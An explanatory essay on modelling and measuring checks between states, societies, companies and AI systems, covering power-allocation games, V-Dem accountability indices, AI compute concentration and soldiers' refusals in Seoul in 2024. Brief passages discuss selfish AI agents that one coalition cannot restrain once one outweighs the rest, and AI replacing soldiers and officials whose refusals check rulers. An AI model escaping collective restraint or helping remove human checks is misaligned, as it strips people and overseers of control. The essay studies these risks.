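Each country first aims to stay out of danger. It then wants as many friends as possible to be out of danger and as many enemies as possible to be not safe, counting every friend and enemy equally. In Li and Morse's version, a country changes its plan only if none of its friends loses by it. Zhang and colleagues let a country abandon an ally if the strength used to support that ally would achieve more elsewhere.

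Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 5, 4 and 3 and are all hostile to one another. They are in balance if each divides its strength so that any two use equal amounts against each other. That amount is the two actors' combined strength minus the third's, divided by two. For A and B, it is (5 + 4 − 3) / 2 = 3.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 2 | 5 |
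| B | 3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Pressure received | 5 | 4 | 3 | |

Each actor faces exactly as much pressure as it has strength, so all three are precarious. This is a Nash equilibrium because no actor can do better by changing only its own plan. For example, if A moved a unit from C to B, C would become safe.

If A's strength rises to 8, A is safe even if B and C spend their combined 7 against it. It can spend 4 on B and 3 on C, which leaves both precarious, and keep 1 in reserve. A could use the spare unit to put either of them in danger. It gains nothing by doing so in the model, because a precarious enemy counts the same as an endangered one, but only A's lack of interest protects B and C. Their position is close to what Pettit means by domination.

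Zhang and colleagues proved general versions of both results for three or more countries that are all hostile to one another. If one country is stronger than all the others combined, it is the only safe country in every equilibrium. If no country is that strong, there is always an equilibrium in which no country is safe. There is no equilibrium in which every country is safe. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the same threshold to AI systems. It suggests that many AI agents could band together to restrain selfish ones, but that this would be useless if one agent were more powerful than the rest combined.

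### More than one stable outcome

Without a dominant actor, the game can end in several ways. With strengths of 5, 4 and 3 again, suppose A and B concentrate on each other. A spends 4 on B and 1 on C, B spends all 4 on A, and C spends 2 on A and 1 on B. A and B are both in danger, and C, the weakest, is safe. A would like to endanger C as well, but it would need 3 units for B and 3 for C, and it has only 5. B has the same difficulty, so neither can improve its position alone.

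Li and Morse found the same pattern among three actors with strengths of 8, 6 and 4. Any of them can be the sole survivor, or all can be precarious. They compare the survivor to Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was trying to draw Austria and Prussia into French affairs to leave herself free to act.

When no actor is dominant, no particular actor's safety is certain in advance. Two AI companies that use their money and lawyers to fight each other could leave a smaller third company better off than either, and a government whose agencies are busy with one company may have few resources left to restrain another.

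Zhang and colleagues also proved that any network of friends and enemies has at least one equilibrium in which no country is in danger and no country helps a friend. They construct it by starting with every country keeping all its strength, then having enemies commit equal amounts against each other. Each step leaves at least one more country with nothing in reserve, so the process must end. This result does not guarantee safety, because other equilibria may exist. One of their six-country examples has a second equilibrium in which two countries are in danger.

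### When relationships and strengths change

Friendships and hostilities are fixed in the game so far, but in real disputes actors choose them. Li and Morse (2017), in *The Countries' Relation Formation Problem*, let each country decide whether to be another's friend, its enemy or neither. Friendship requires both countries to agree, but either can create hostility alone. Universal hostility is therefore always stable, because no country can end a hostile relationship by itself. If one country has more power than all the others combined, the pattern of friends and enemies that suits it best is also stable, so it can have the alliances it prefers as well as its own safety.

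Another version, *The Power Allocation Game on Dynamic Networks* (Li and Morse, 2018), lets links appear and disappear on a schedule that all the countries know. Li and Morse proved that a stable series of plans exists for any schedule, as long as countries can recall and reassign all their strength at each step. That condition is demanding, since a ministry, for example, can't take back the years it has spent moving its work to one company's model.

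More friends can also leave an actor worse off. *The Power Allocation Game on A Network* (Li and Morse, 2018) gives an example in which two enemies have strengths of 8 and 6, and a weak country with strength 1 is a friend of both. Even with the weak country's help, the country with 6 has only 7 against 8, so it cannot be safe. If the weak country values a beaten enemy more than it values this friend, it does better to join the stronger side. If the weak country had 2 units instead of 1, it could have kept its friend out of danger. Small actors may therefore abandon a check just because they doubt their help would be enough.

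Zhang and colleagues built another version in which strength changes too. At each step, a randomly chosen country gains a unit of strength if it is safe, loses one if it is in danger and stays the same if it is precarious. Strength cannot fall below zero or rise above a ceiling that is the same for every country. The country then revises its plan. With probability 1, this process settles in finite time at an equilibrium of the original game. By then every safe country has reached the ceiling, and any country in danger has no strength left.

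In the balanced case, A, B and C stay at 5, 4 and 3 permanently because all three are precarious. Once A has 8, it grows at each of its turns until it reaches the ceiling, while B and C remain at 4 and 3. But only something outside the model can take A from 5 to 8, perhaps a technical breakthrough or a large new supply of chips.

Growth in the model also doesn't compound, since a safe country gains one unit per turn whether it has 8 or 80. A leader that used its AI to build better AI could extend its lead faster, leaving its rivals much less time to respond.

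### Tests against history

Zhang and colleagues first tested the game on the Second World War. For each year from 1939 to 1945, they built a signed network from records of alliances and military disputes, and took each country's strength from an index of national capability. They then ran the game 10,000 times from random starting plans. They call the share of runs in which a country ended up out of danger its survival likelihood, and they predicted war on the country's territory if that share was below one half.

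The predictions were right more than 70 per cent of the time in each year and 76.8 per cent on average. Zhang and colleagues call this competitive with earlier studies, which they say typically reach 60 to 75 per cent. However, most countries had no war on their territory even in these years. There was no war in 336 of the 393 cases in the paper's tables, so predicting peace every time would have been right 85 per cent of the time.

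The game, or the network behind it, still does better than chance at identifying countries at greater risk of war. War occurred in about a third of the cases that the model marked as dangerous (40 of 119), but in only 6 per cent of the others (17 of 274).

But the model probably didn't predict anything in advance. The paper describes the outcomes as those of the following year, but the tables seem to record the same year. They show no war in the Netherlands for 1939, war for 1940, when Germany invaded, and war for 1945, although there was none in 1946. The hostile links come from that same year's military disputes, so a country under attack would have had enemies in the network because of the attack the model was supposed to predict.

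Some of the records are also hard to believe. The tables show no war on Chinese territory in any of the seven years, so each time the model rated China safe, it counted as a success. They show the same for the Soviet Union, and mark the United States and Britain as enemies in 1939 and 1940.

The second test covers 1955 to 2002. Zhang and colleagues predicted that a country's economy would grow in the following year if its survival likelihood was above one half, and they were right 80.8 per cent of the time on average. Guessing that every economy will grow again does well, because most economies grow in most years. In 1955 that guess would have been right for 92 per cent of the countries, against 83.7 per cent for the model. That year the model predicted decline for Sweden, Ecuador, Peru and Israel, all of which grew, and missed the four economies that shrank. Across the four years for which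 the paper gives full results, the model predicted decline 17 times and was right three times, for Iran and Cambodia in 1979 and Iraq in 1991. The test gives little support to the general rule that safe countries grow and endangered ones shrink, although war and revolution can wreck an economy.

Zhang and colleagues simulated networks of 100 invented countries. More links, or a higher proportion of hostile ones, lowered average strength and increased inequality. They also measured how close each network was to splitting into two camps, with only friends inside each camp and only enemies between them. Three mutual enemies, like 16th-century Spain, England and France, cannot split this way. When links were few and mostly friendly, countries in networks closer to this split ended up stronger on average and more equal. When links were few and mostly hostile, closeness to the split was only weakly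 related to inequality, and the direction of the relation changed when the researchers altered the rules.

These simulations show what follows from the game's rules, but real countries may behave differently. Even within the model, countries can be equal without their people being free, because two evenly matched blocs could each contain governments that nobody at home can check.

### The race between state and society

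Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model checks inside a country as a contest between the elite that controls the state and the rest of society. The elite builds state capacity, such as tax offices, courts and police, which can provide public services but can also control people. Society builds its own capacity to organise through associations, protests, strikes and political parties. Both capacities and luck affect who wins, and the winner decides how to use the country's resources.

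Each side chooses how much to invest in capacity. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, an earlier version of the paper, calls the result "ongoing competition" when neither side gives up. Extra investment helps most when the contest is close. If one side is far ahead, more capacity barely changes its chances, and the side behind may not think catching up is worth the investment. Building capacity also takes more resources below a certain threshold. A state's first tax office needs trained staff, records and supervisors, while the hundredth can use much of what already exists.

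In the model, the long-run outcome depends on how strong the elite and society are at the start. If the elite starts far ahead, it dominates society and the state becomes despotic. If society starts far ahead, the state stays weak. If they start close together, each keeps investing in response to the other, and the result is an inclusive state in which both are strong. State capacity is highest in the inclusive case, because a despotic elite has less reason to keep building it once it dominates society.

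Acemoglu and Robinson chose Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro to illustrate the three outcomes of their theory. In 1600 Switzerland and the lands that became Prussia belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and had inherited similar institutions. Prussia became despotic, while Switzerland built a capable state that answered to its people. Montenegro was mountainous and organised in clans, as parts of Switzerland had been, but had hardly any state until the 20th century. The cases show how similar places might have diverged, but they do not rule out other explanations.

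The model implies that the same event can help one country and harm another. Suppose, on an invented scale, that AI adds 3 points to the strength of every state. In a country where the state had 2 points and society had 5, the two would become evenly matched, and the race between them might begin. In a country where both had 5, the state would now have 8, and society might stop competing. Despotism becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts, so delay would favour the state in the second country.

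In the power-allocation game, actors grow stronger when they are safe, so evenly matched rivals stay precarious and none of them grows. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of a race between state and society, actors grow stronger in response to competition, so evenly matched rivals push each other to grow. Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption seems closer to the truth for the leading actors in AI. China responded to American chip controls by investing in its own chips, and AI companies spend more when their rivals do. The power-allocation game may fit weaker actors better, because a small company cut off from chips, or a union losing members, may have too little left to invest in response to pressure.

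Society's strength in the race comes partly from the state's need for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, which encouraged more responsive institutions. Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not let the state replace citizens in those roles, so it can represent AI as increasing the state's capacity but not as a substitute for society's cooperation.

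Acemoglu and Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* describes a similar idea with a map that has society's power on one axis and the state's on the other. Liberty survives in a corridor where the two are roughly balanced. The book does not plot any country's path with numbers. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to do so by having four AI models score twelve countries from 0 to 10 on each axis for each decade up to 2020. For each decade, a model listed the main events before giving its scores, taking its earlier scores into account.

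The results for most countries matched the book's theory. One model's final scores put India inside the corridor, with 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state, and Lebanon well below it, with 4.8 and 1.9. China and Iran ended up with dominant states. Zambia was the exception. Songhori expected it to have a state that existed mostly on paper, but the models put it in the corridor because power had changed hands peacefully since 1991.

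Songhori compared the scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. The scores for society's power followed V-Dem's closely in China, France, Chile and Britain, but changes from one period to the next matched less closely. For the state's power, the changes hardly matched in most countries. Songhori attributes this partly to V-Dem's measure, which covers control of territory and hardly varies in established states. V-Dem was probably in the models' training data, as Songhori acknowledges, and the book presumably was too, so the agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. Still, this seems to be the closest anyone has come to quantifying the corridor, and the method is cheap enough for others to repeat with different questions.

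### Simulated AI races

Mathematical models of this kind leave out bluffing, spying and broken promises, which people can act out in a role-playing game. In Intelligence Rising, a game that began in 2018, teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

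Companies usually ended up in a race. They told governments that safety mattered to them but often gave it less weight internally. American companies sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China, so the players generally formed two blocs. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. Government policy tended to be slow and reactive, and American elections disrupted long-term plans.

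Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, which left more than one powerful actor. But when one bloc was about to win, the losing bloc often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. The three-actor example helps explain this. B and C can hold A while it has 7 but not once it has 8, so they have a strong reason to act before then. The power-allocation game does not capture this danger because its actors respond only to present strengths. Actors may be more likely to fight when they expect to lose a check than after they have lost it.

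Players found it hard to cooperate and mostly managed it when governments stepped in, through partnerships with companies in the United States or nationalisation in China. Teams often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that protects the autonomy of states with opposing ideologies, so that losing the race would not mean losing everything. But such an agreement has the same weakness as an AI's promises to people in Mohseni's model.

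Disputes like the later one between Anthropic and the Department of War also arose in the games. American companies and leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons. They settled these disputes by trading policies or resources, whereas the real one went to court in 2026.

This evidence comes from the facilitators' answers to a specialist's structured questions about what they remembered, not from a count of what happened in each game. The designers also built the game around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the frequency of races in the games is not a reliable estimate of their likelihood in the world. The games are more useful for finding moves that a mathematical model has left out, such as a losing bloc resorting to force.

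### Law, kinds of power and AI systems

The models and the game leave out different things.

| Approach | Actors | Friendships | Power | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power allocation (Zhang and colleagues) | Any number of countries | Fixed | One number per country | None |
| Choice of friends and enemies (Li and Morse) | Any number of countries | Chosen by the countries | One number per country | None |
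| State–society race (Acemoglu and Robinson) | One elite and one society | None | One capacity for each side | Part of the state's capacity |
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Governments and AI companies | Open to negotiation | Researchers, computing power, data and military force | Policies and agreements |

A single number for strength hides the differences between forms of power. In the power-allocation game, 3 units allocated against an enemy always cancel 3 units of its strength. But a company's data cannot stop a police raid, and police cannot easily undo a persuasive story that millions have read. A modeller could give each form of power its own matrix, but would then have to decide how far an advantage in one makes up for weakness in another. Dahl's attempt to reduce power to one measure ran into a similar problem.

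Law is harder to add to the power-allocation game, which would give Judge Lin's court a strength close to zero even though officials obeyed her injunction. A modeller could treat the court as a friend that lends strength to whichever side it rules for, but that strength would come from other people's willingness to obey the ruling and could vary from case to case. The modeller would have to explain when officials comply, which is closer to Weingast's coordination problem than to dividing fixed resources.

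None of the four approaches treats an AI system as a separate actor. A modeller could add one to the power-allocation game as a fourth country, but the game assumes that each actor has its own strength, and the system's would come from computers that belong to someone else. If a government shut down the owner's data centres, the system and its owner would both lose strength at once. It would also be unclear whether to count copies of one model that work for opposing sides as one actor or several.

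Nobody seems to have fitted any of these models to data on checks between governments, companies, citizens and AI systems. Zhang and colleagues could use existing indexes because governments and researchers have counted soldiers, steel and alliances for generations. Comparable figures for the strength of an AI company, a court or a protest movement are much harder to find.

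## Measuring who can check whom

Measuring checks involves counting an actor's resources, such as soldiers and steel, its formal rights to constrain another actor, and how much it actually constrains that actor. The United States Congress, for example, has money and staff, and the Constitution gives it control over public spending. How often it uses that control to stop a president can change within a year, even while its budget and the Constitution stay the same.

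### Resources

Zhang and colleagues' network game identified countries at risk of war somewhat better than chance. It took each country's strength from the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages the country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. For example, a country scores 10 per cent, or 0.10, if it has 20 per cent of the world's population, 14 per cent of its urban population, 4 per cent of its iron and steel production, 6 per cent of its energy consumption, 2 per cent of its military spending and 14 per cent of its military personnel.

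The index gives its six components equal weight, which is arbitrary. Three of them count people, so a large poor country can outscore a small rich one with better weapons. None of the six covers chips, data or software, and the index has no scores for companies.

For AI, the closest equivalents are shares of chips and computing power. Stead and Hobbs give figures for chips, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates who owns and uses computing power.

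| What the share measures | Who holds it | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, a Taiwanese company | About 90% | Reported in 2026 |
| Sales of AI chips, by value | Nvidia | 83% | First quarter of 2026 |
| AI computing power owned | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 71% | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| AI computing power sold since 2022 | Google | About 25% | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
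| AI computing power used | OpenAI | 10–15% | End of 2025 |
| AI computing power used | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together | Probably under half | End of 2025 |

The leader's share is smaller at each step from making chips to using them. But ownership is becoming more concentrated, as the five large owners' share has risen from 63 per cent in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds, but that would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5 per cent between them, which is implausible for two such large buyers. Epoch publishes its method, so its estimate is safer.

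According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among named companies, then checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. This method can detect a rise of eight points over almost two years, but a change of one or two points could easily be an error.

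According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google gets around three quarters of its computing power from chips it designed itself, while the other large owners of computing power rely mostly on Nvidia's. By Emerson's rule, Nvidia therefore has less power over Google than its market share suggests.

Owning computing power also differs from using it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that Google's total includes what its AI laboratory uses, what its other products use and what it rents to cloud customers. A developer that rents its computing power could lose it if the owner cut it off, and figures on use alone would not show this dependence.

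Computing power is also an imperfect measure of how much people rely on a company's models, because some of it goes to research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates for five leading developers that cover research, training and inference (running finished models). Counting users or revenue could produce a different ranking, since a free chatbot may have far more users than a coding tool that earns more money.

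### Why a concentration score is not enough

Economists often summarize market shares with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities use the index to judge mergers, but it does not show whether one actor is larger than all the others together, which determines whether an actor can dominate in the power-allocation game.

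| Shares (%) | Herfindahl score | Largest share minus all the others | Stable winner in the coalition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and seven of 7 | 2,944 | +2 | 51 alone |
| 40, 30, 20 and 10 | 3,000 | −20 | 30, 20 and 10 |
| 40, 31, 20 and 9 | 3,042 | −20 | 40, 31 and 9 |

An actor with a 51 per cent share outweighs its seven rivals combined. When four actors hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the score is higher, but the actors with 30 and 20 per cent can together outweigh the leader.

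Moving one point from the smallest actor to the second-largest barely changes the score, but it lets the leader into the winning coalition. The leader's three rivals now have 31, 20 and 9 points, so the strongest outweighs the other two combined and the alliance of all three is no longer stable.

A measure of checks should therefore at least report the leader's share minus everyone else's combined share. This margin is +66 points for Nvidia's chip sales and about −50 for Google's computing power. But Nvidia's margin compares it only with other chip sellers. The Commerce Department sells no chips, yet it has the legal power to decide which countries may buy Nvidia's.

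### Formal rights to constrain

Witold Henisz, a management scholar, measured formal constraints on governments with an index that runs from 0 to 1. A higher score means it is harder for any one political actor to change policy. The index starts from the number of branches of government that can veto a change, such as the two chambers of a legislature. Each extra veto adds less to the score than the one before. The index then adjusts for party control, because a chamber run by the president's party is less likely to use its veto than one run by opponents.

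This method scores a president as more constrained after the president's party loses one chamber in an election, even if the constitution hasn't changed. The index relies on public facts about constitutions and election results, so two researchers should get similar scores. But it assumes that politicians with a veto and a reason to use it will do so. If a majority opposed the president but was too frightened to vote that way, the index would overstate the constraint. It also leaves out journalists, strikers and companies, none of which has a formal veto.

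### Constraint in practice

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, collects expert judgements on how governments behave. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, used its data to build indices of three kinds of accountability:

- **Vertical accountability** is what citizens exercise through elections and parties. The index combines the quality of elections, the share of people who may vote, whether voters choose the head of the executive directly or indirectly, and how freely parties can operate.
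- **Horizontal accountability** is what other state institutions exercise. It covers the independence of courts, whether the government obeys them, whether the legislature questions and investigates officials, and whether bodies such as an ombudsman do so too.
- **Diagonal accountability** is what the media and civil society exercise. It covers press freedom, freedom of expression, civil society organisations and public debate. Journalists cannot remove a minister, so their success depends on voters, courts or legislatures acting on what they report.

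A country without elections has no election quality to rate. If researchers treated the rating as ordinary missing data, they would lose the most important fact here, which is that the country has no elections. The model therefore accounts for whether an institution exists before accounting for how well it works, and a country without elections gets a lower vertical score.

Countries with weak accountability can differ greatly in which kind they lack. In 2016 Iran had comparatively strong oversight bodies, while Bangladesh had weak ones but a civil society that brought its diagonal score close to the world average. In South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984, diagonal accountability in 1990 and vertical accountability only after the 1994 elections. In *From de-jure to de-facto*, Lindberg, Lührmann and Mechkova compared formal institutions with working ones in 173 countries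 since 1900. They found that, unlike in South Africa, most aspects of working vertical accountability usually came first, while vigorous parliaments and independent high courts developed rather late.

Lührmann and colleagues also combined the three indices into one, but this overall score correlates almost perfectly with the diagonal index (0.97 out of a maximum of 1). Vertical and horizontal accountability are less closely correlated, at 0.72. The separate scores are therefore more useful for finding out which check has weakened.

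To test the overall index, they examined whether countries with more accountable governments had lower infant mortality, as many scholars expect. Countries that scored higher on the index did, whereas higher scores on a World Bank index of the same subject were weakly associated with higher infant mortality. The new index's link to infant mortality became much weaker when the analysis included both indices. The test suggests that the scores contain information about how well countries are governed, but it can't show that the horizontal index, for example, measures courts and legislatures rather than good government in general.

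### From expert ratings to scores

According to *The V-Dem Measurement Model*, about five experts independently rate each country in each year. Most questions use a scale from 0 to 4. A simple average would be misleading, because one expert may be stricter than another. To detect this, V-Dem has experts rate the same short, invented cases, and some of them also rate extra countries. If one expert gives 2 to an invented legislature that most others rate 3, the model treats that expert's 2 as roughly equal to the others' 3. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings often differ from their peers' for no consistent reason.

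The result is a best estimate with an uncertainty range. V-Dem counts a difference between two scores as real only if their ranges do not overlap. If a court's independence score had a range of 2.4 to 3.0 in one year and 2.0 to 2.6 in the next, the apparent fall could be measurement error. A further statistical step combines related estimates into an index.

V-Dem's *Download the data* warns against comparing scores from different yearly editions. Experts join and leave the project, and those who stay may revise old ratings when they learn more. To follow a country over time, a reader should take every year's score from the latest edition.

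The model can correct for differences among the experts, but not for an error they all share. If all five relied on the same news reports or disliked the same government, their agreement would make the score look more certain than it should.

### Checks on governments in 2025

Using V-Dem's data up to the end of 2025, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 that were becoming more democratic, down from 27. Media censorship was the most common tactic, affecting 32 of the 44, and repression of civil society affected 30. Both weaken diagonal accountability.

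On a scale from 0 to 1, the United States' score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year. This was the largest yearly fall on record and took the score to its lowest level in over a century. The score for judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Two ratings of how closely the executive is overseen, each out of 4, also fell between 2023 and 2025, one from 3.2 to 1.4 and the other from 3.7 to 2.3.

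Congress had the same constitutional powers throughout. Nord and colleagues write that the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected federal funding on its own authority, and that Congress seems to have given up much of its role. Henisz's method would explain part of the fall, because Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers. But one party has often controlled all three without such a fall, so a measure of formal vetoes and party control would not have captured most of the decline the experts saw.

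The American election scores did not fall, but experts reassess elections only in the years when they take place, so the scores for 2025 describe the 2024 election. They don't show whether voters' check on the government was still intact in 2025. The report also came out before most of the year's disputes over AI, including Anthropic's lawsuits.

V-Dem's three indices measure checks on governments. People, states, enterprises and AI systems can check one another in twelve directions, and the indices cover people's checks on the state well. Horizontal accountability involves checks between parts of the state, which the four-actor table treats as a single actor. The indices don't measure how well workers can check an employer or how well anyone can check an AI system.

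### An index for AI that nobody has computed

Researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025 to fill part of this gap. It would track power among academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. The index does not count AI systems as actors because it concerns the groups that shape them.

The index starts from Dahl's idea that power is a relationship between two actors, and it describes each relationship in six parts instead of one number. The Department of War's power over Anthropic can serve as an example:

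- **Bases** are the resources the stronger party can draw on. The department had contracts to award and legal powers over its suppliers.
- **Means** are the ways it uses them, such as threatening to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- **Scope** is the set of decisions it can affect, here the terms on which Anthropic supplied Claude.
- **Degree** is how much it changes the likelihood of each decision. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not drop the last two.
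- **Cost to the party using power** includes the months the department would need to replace Claude.
- **Cost to the other party** includes the business Anthropic stood to lose.

The proposal describes the last item as the cost of complying in one place and the cost of refusing in another. A finished index should record both, because a company that would lose a billion dollars by refusing may still refuse if it expects to lose two billion by complying.

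The designers want to use the Delphi method to choose the indicators. Facilitators would put questions to experts from all four groups, show everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and repeat this until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a campaigner from a small charity might otherwise defer to a well-known professor or a company's chief scientist. The designers do not aim for equal power because they think, for example, that governments should have more power than companies over the law.

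The designers have not computed the index. They follow a handbook that divides building an index into ten steps, and their proposal covers only the first, developing a theory of what to measure. They still conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. All three are changes in resources, and the designers warn against equating resources with power. Their conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't yet rest on the kind of evidence the index would collect.

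### Indicators and alarms without values

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest tracking two qualities of a society, aspiration and stability. Aspiration means people have freedom and opportunity. Possible indicators are how often people start companies, how widely computing power and other benefits are spread, and public trust. Stability means power is shared and the society can absorb shocks. Its indicators include market concentration, how well accountability mechanisms work, and how strongly the system reacts in a crisis. A society with high stability but low aspiration would be orderly but stagnant, while one with high aspiration but low stability would be inventive but at risk of collapse.

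They also suggest giving each balance of power a volatility score for how quickly or violently it might break down. Governments would intervene when an indicator crossed a set threshold, for example when market concentration rose too high or volatility rose far above its usual level. Other triggers, such as a systematic failure of checks between actors, would require judgement. These measures are meant to help policymakers tell a temporary surge of power from a lasting change, so that they act neither too early nor too late.

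Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give no values for any of these indicators, scores or thresholds. Without a number, an official under pressure from a large company can always say the threshold has not yet been reached. One defensible threshold is the point at which one actor outweighs all the others combined, but a government that waited until then would act too late. A warning level would have to be lower, and choosing it would require evidence on how fast a leader can pull ahead.

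Some of the indicators also measure things other than checks. The number of people starting companies, for example, may be high in a country where none of them could challenge the government or the largest AI developer. Such figures can help in judging whether a society is thriving, but a table of checks needs evidence about particular pairs of actors.

### What a yearly table of checks would need

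For each pair of actors, such a table would need entries for capacity, use and effect in each direction. Capacity is what one actor could do to the other, given its resources and legal rights. Use is what it did that year. Effect is how much this changed the other's behavior. The 2026 dispute over Claude shows why the three should stay separate.

| | The Department of War's check on Anthropic | Anthropic's check on the Department of War |
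|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Contracts, legal powers over suppliers, and alternatives to Claude | A product the department used, other customers, and the right to sue |
| Use | A deadline, two designations and an order to contractors | A refusal and two lawsuits |
| Effect | Anthropic lost defence business but kept its two prohibitions | Anthropic won relief from the wider boycott, but one designation stayed in force and the department did not accept its terms |

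The department had more capacity than Anthropic and used it heavily, yet it did not get the change it had demanded. Readers of a table that listed only capacity would have expected Anthropic to give in. If the table listed only the outcome, it would leave out what Anthropic lost by refusing, which other companies will consider before they refuse a demand.

Researchers could take some of the capacity entries from market shares and indexes of legal powers. They could measure uses by counting lawsuits, fines, strikes and refusals. To measure effects, they would need experts to estimate how likely the other actor's conduct would have been without the check. This applies Dahl's measure of power to a whole year.

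Twelve directions with three entries each make 36 entries a year for one country. Separate entries for each of the five forms of power would make 180, and if five experts rated each entry, a full round would need 900 ratings. The survey would be large but feasible, since V-Dem tracks more than 600 attributes of democracy with the help of over 4,200 experts.

The table should also cover checks within each kind of actor, such as courts checking ministries and boards checking chief executives. An average rating for enterprises would be of little use, because a cloud company with its own chips and a start-up that rents from it have very different power over the state. Rating a few important, named actors of each kind every year would be better.

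V-Dem's experience suggests several rules for comparing years. Experts should all rate the same invented cases, so that a stricter rater in one year is not mistaken for a weaker check. Each edition should rescore earlier years by the same method and publish a range for each estimate. Every entry should show the date of its evidence, to prevent confusion like that over the American election scores.

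### Checks that leave no record

If a regulator imposed no fines last year, counting fines cannot show whether it is powerless or whether companies fear it so much that none of them broke the rules.

One remedy is to ask experts about hypothetical cases. V-Dem asks them how likely a legislature would be to investigate if the executive did something illegal or unethical, so a legislature can score high even in a year without a scandal. The answers are still opinions, and are least reliable for institutions that nobody has tested recently. Before 2026, few experts could have said how a court would respond if the government blacklisted an American AI company.

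Documents can sometimes show what an actor considered and abandoned. Anthropic's lawsuits forced the government to hand over its record of the dispute, and a similar record might show officials dropping a plan because they expected to lose in court. But such records usually appear only when deterrence has failed and somebody has sued. Interviews with former officials and employees could cover cases that never led to a lawsuit, though they may exaggerate how much they respected the rules.

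Researchers can also compare conduct before and after a check appears. The reporting duty in New York's RAISE Act will cover only developers above a certain revenue, so researchers could compare them with slightly smaller ones. A successful reporting law will make incidents seem more common at first, so researchers should not rely on report counts alone. Evidence from outside laboratories, such as Transluce's discovery of OpenAI's intrusions, would help show whether incidents became rarer.

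### Disagreement and alliances

Experts on AI companies would probably disagree more than experts on elections, because much of the evidence is secret. The people who know most about an AI developer often work for it or own its shares. Its critics are more independent but may have to guess what happens inside. With only five raters, a well-informed insider who disagrees with the others could look unreliable, and a model that gives more weight to raters who agree with each other would count the insider's rating less.

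In the Delphi method, participants see a summary of the group's views and may move towards them, while V-Dem's experts work alone and a statistical model accounts for their differences. Delphi seems better suited to deciding what to ask, since everyone must use the same definitions. Independent ratings are better for the scores themselves, because readers should see lasting disagreement between, say, company engineers and trade unionists.

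Scores for pairs of actors also don't account for alliances. If an actor's three rivals have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the actor is stronger than each of them whether its own strength is 10 or 13, but it is stronger than all three combined only if its strength is 13. The table therefore needs another entry for each actor, showing whether all the others together could stop it and whether they are likely to try.

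The second part of that entry is harder. Lührmann and colleagues assume that different kinds of accountability mostly reinforce one another, but they note that overseers who disagree can weaken each other. Collusion would also be hard to detect. If a government and an AI company had quietly agreed not to check each other, the table would show high capacity and almost no use of it on both sides, just as it would if each had deterred the other.

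## When AI replaces the people whose cooperation rulers need

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation, which limits their power in a way that no constitution mentions and even a careful table of checks could miss. They need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to apply their policies, workers to produce goods and taxpayers to fund the government. Any of these people can refuse, or do the job slowly and badly. They seldom have to, because a ruler who expects refusal will often avoid giving the order.

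*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this check works within the security forces. If a government mistreats its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. If AI did their jobs, a government might face neither risk.

### Refusals in Seoul

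This check operated in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly, declared martial law at 22:27 and sent soldiers and police there. The Assembly had the constitutional right to demand that he lift martial law. The Constitutional Court (2025) found in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* that he told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside.

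*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times, starting at 22:46, to let the soldiers' helicopters cross Seoul's airspace, because he could not get a clear answer about the purpose of the flight. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, after a 40-minute delay, and by 01:02 enough lawmakers had reached the Assembly to vote to end martial law. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, had orders to bring lawmakers out but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The chief of police sent officers to the Assembly but did not carry out an order to arrest its members.

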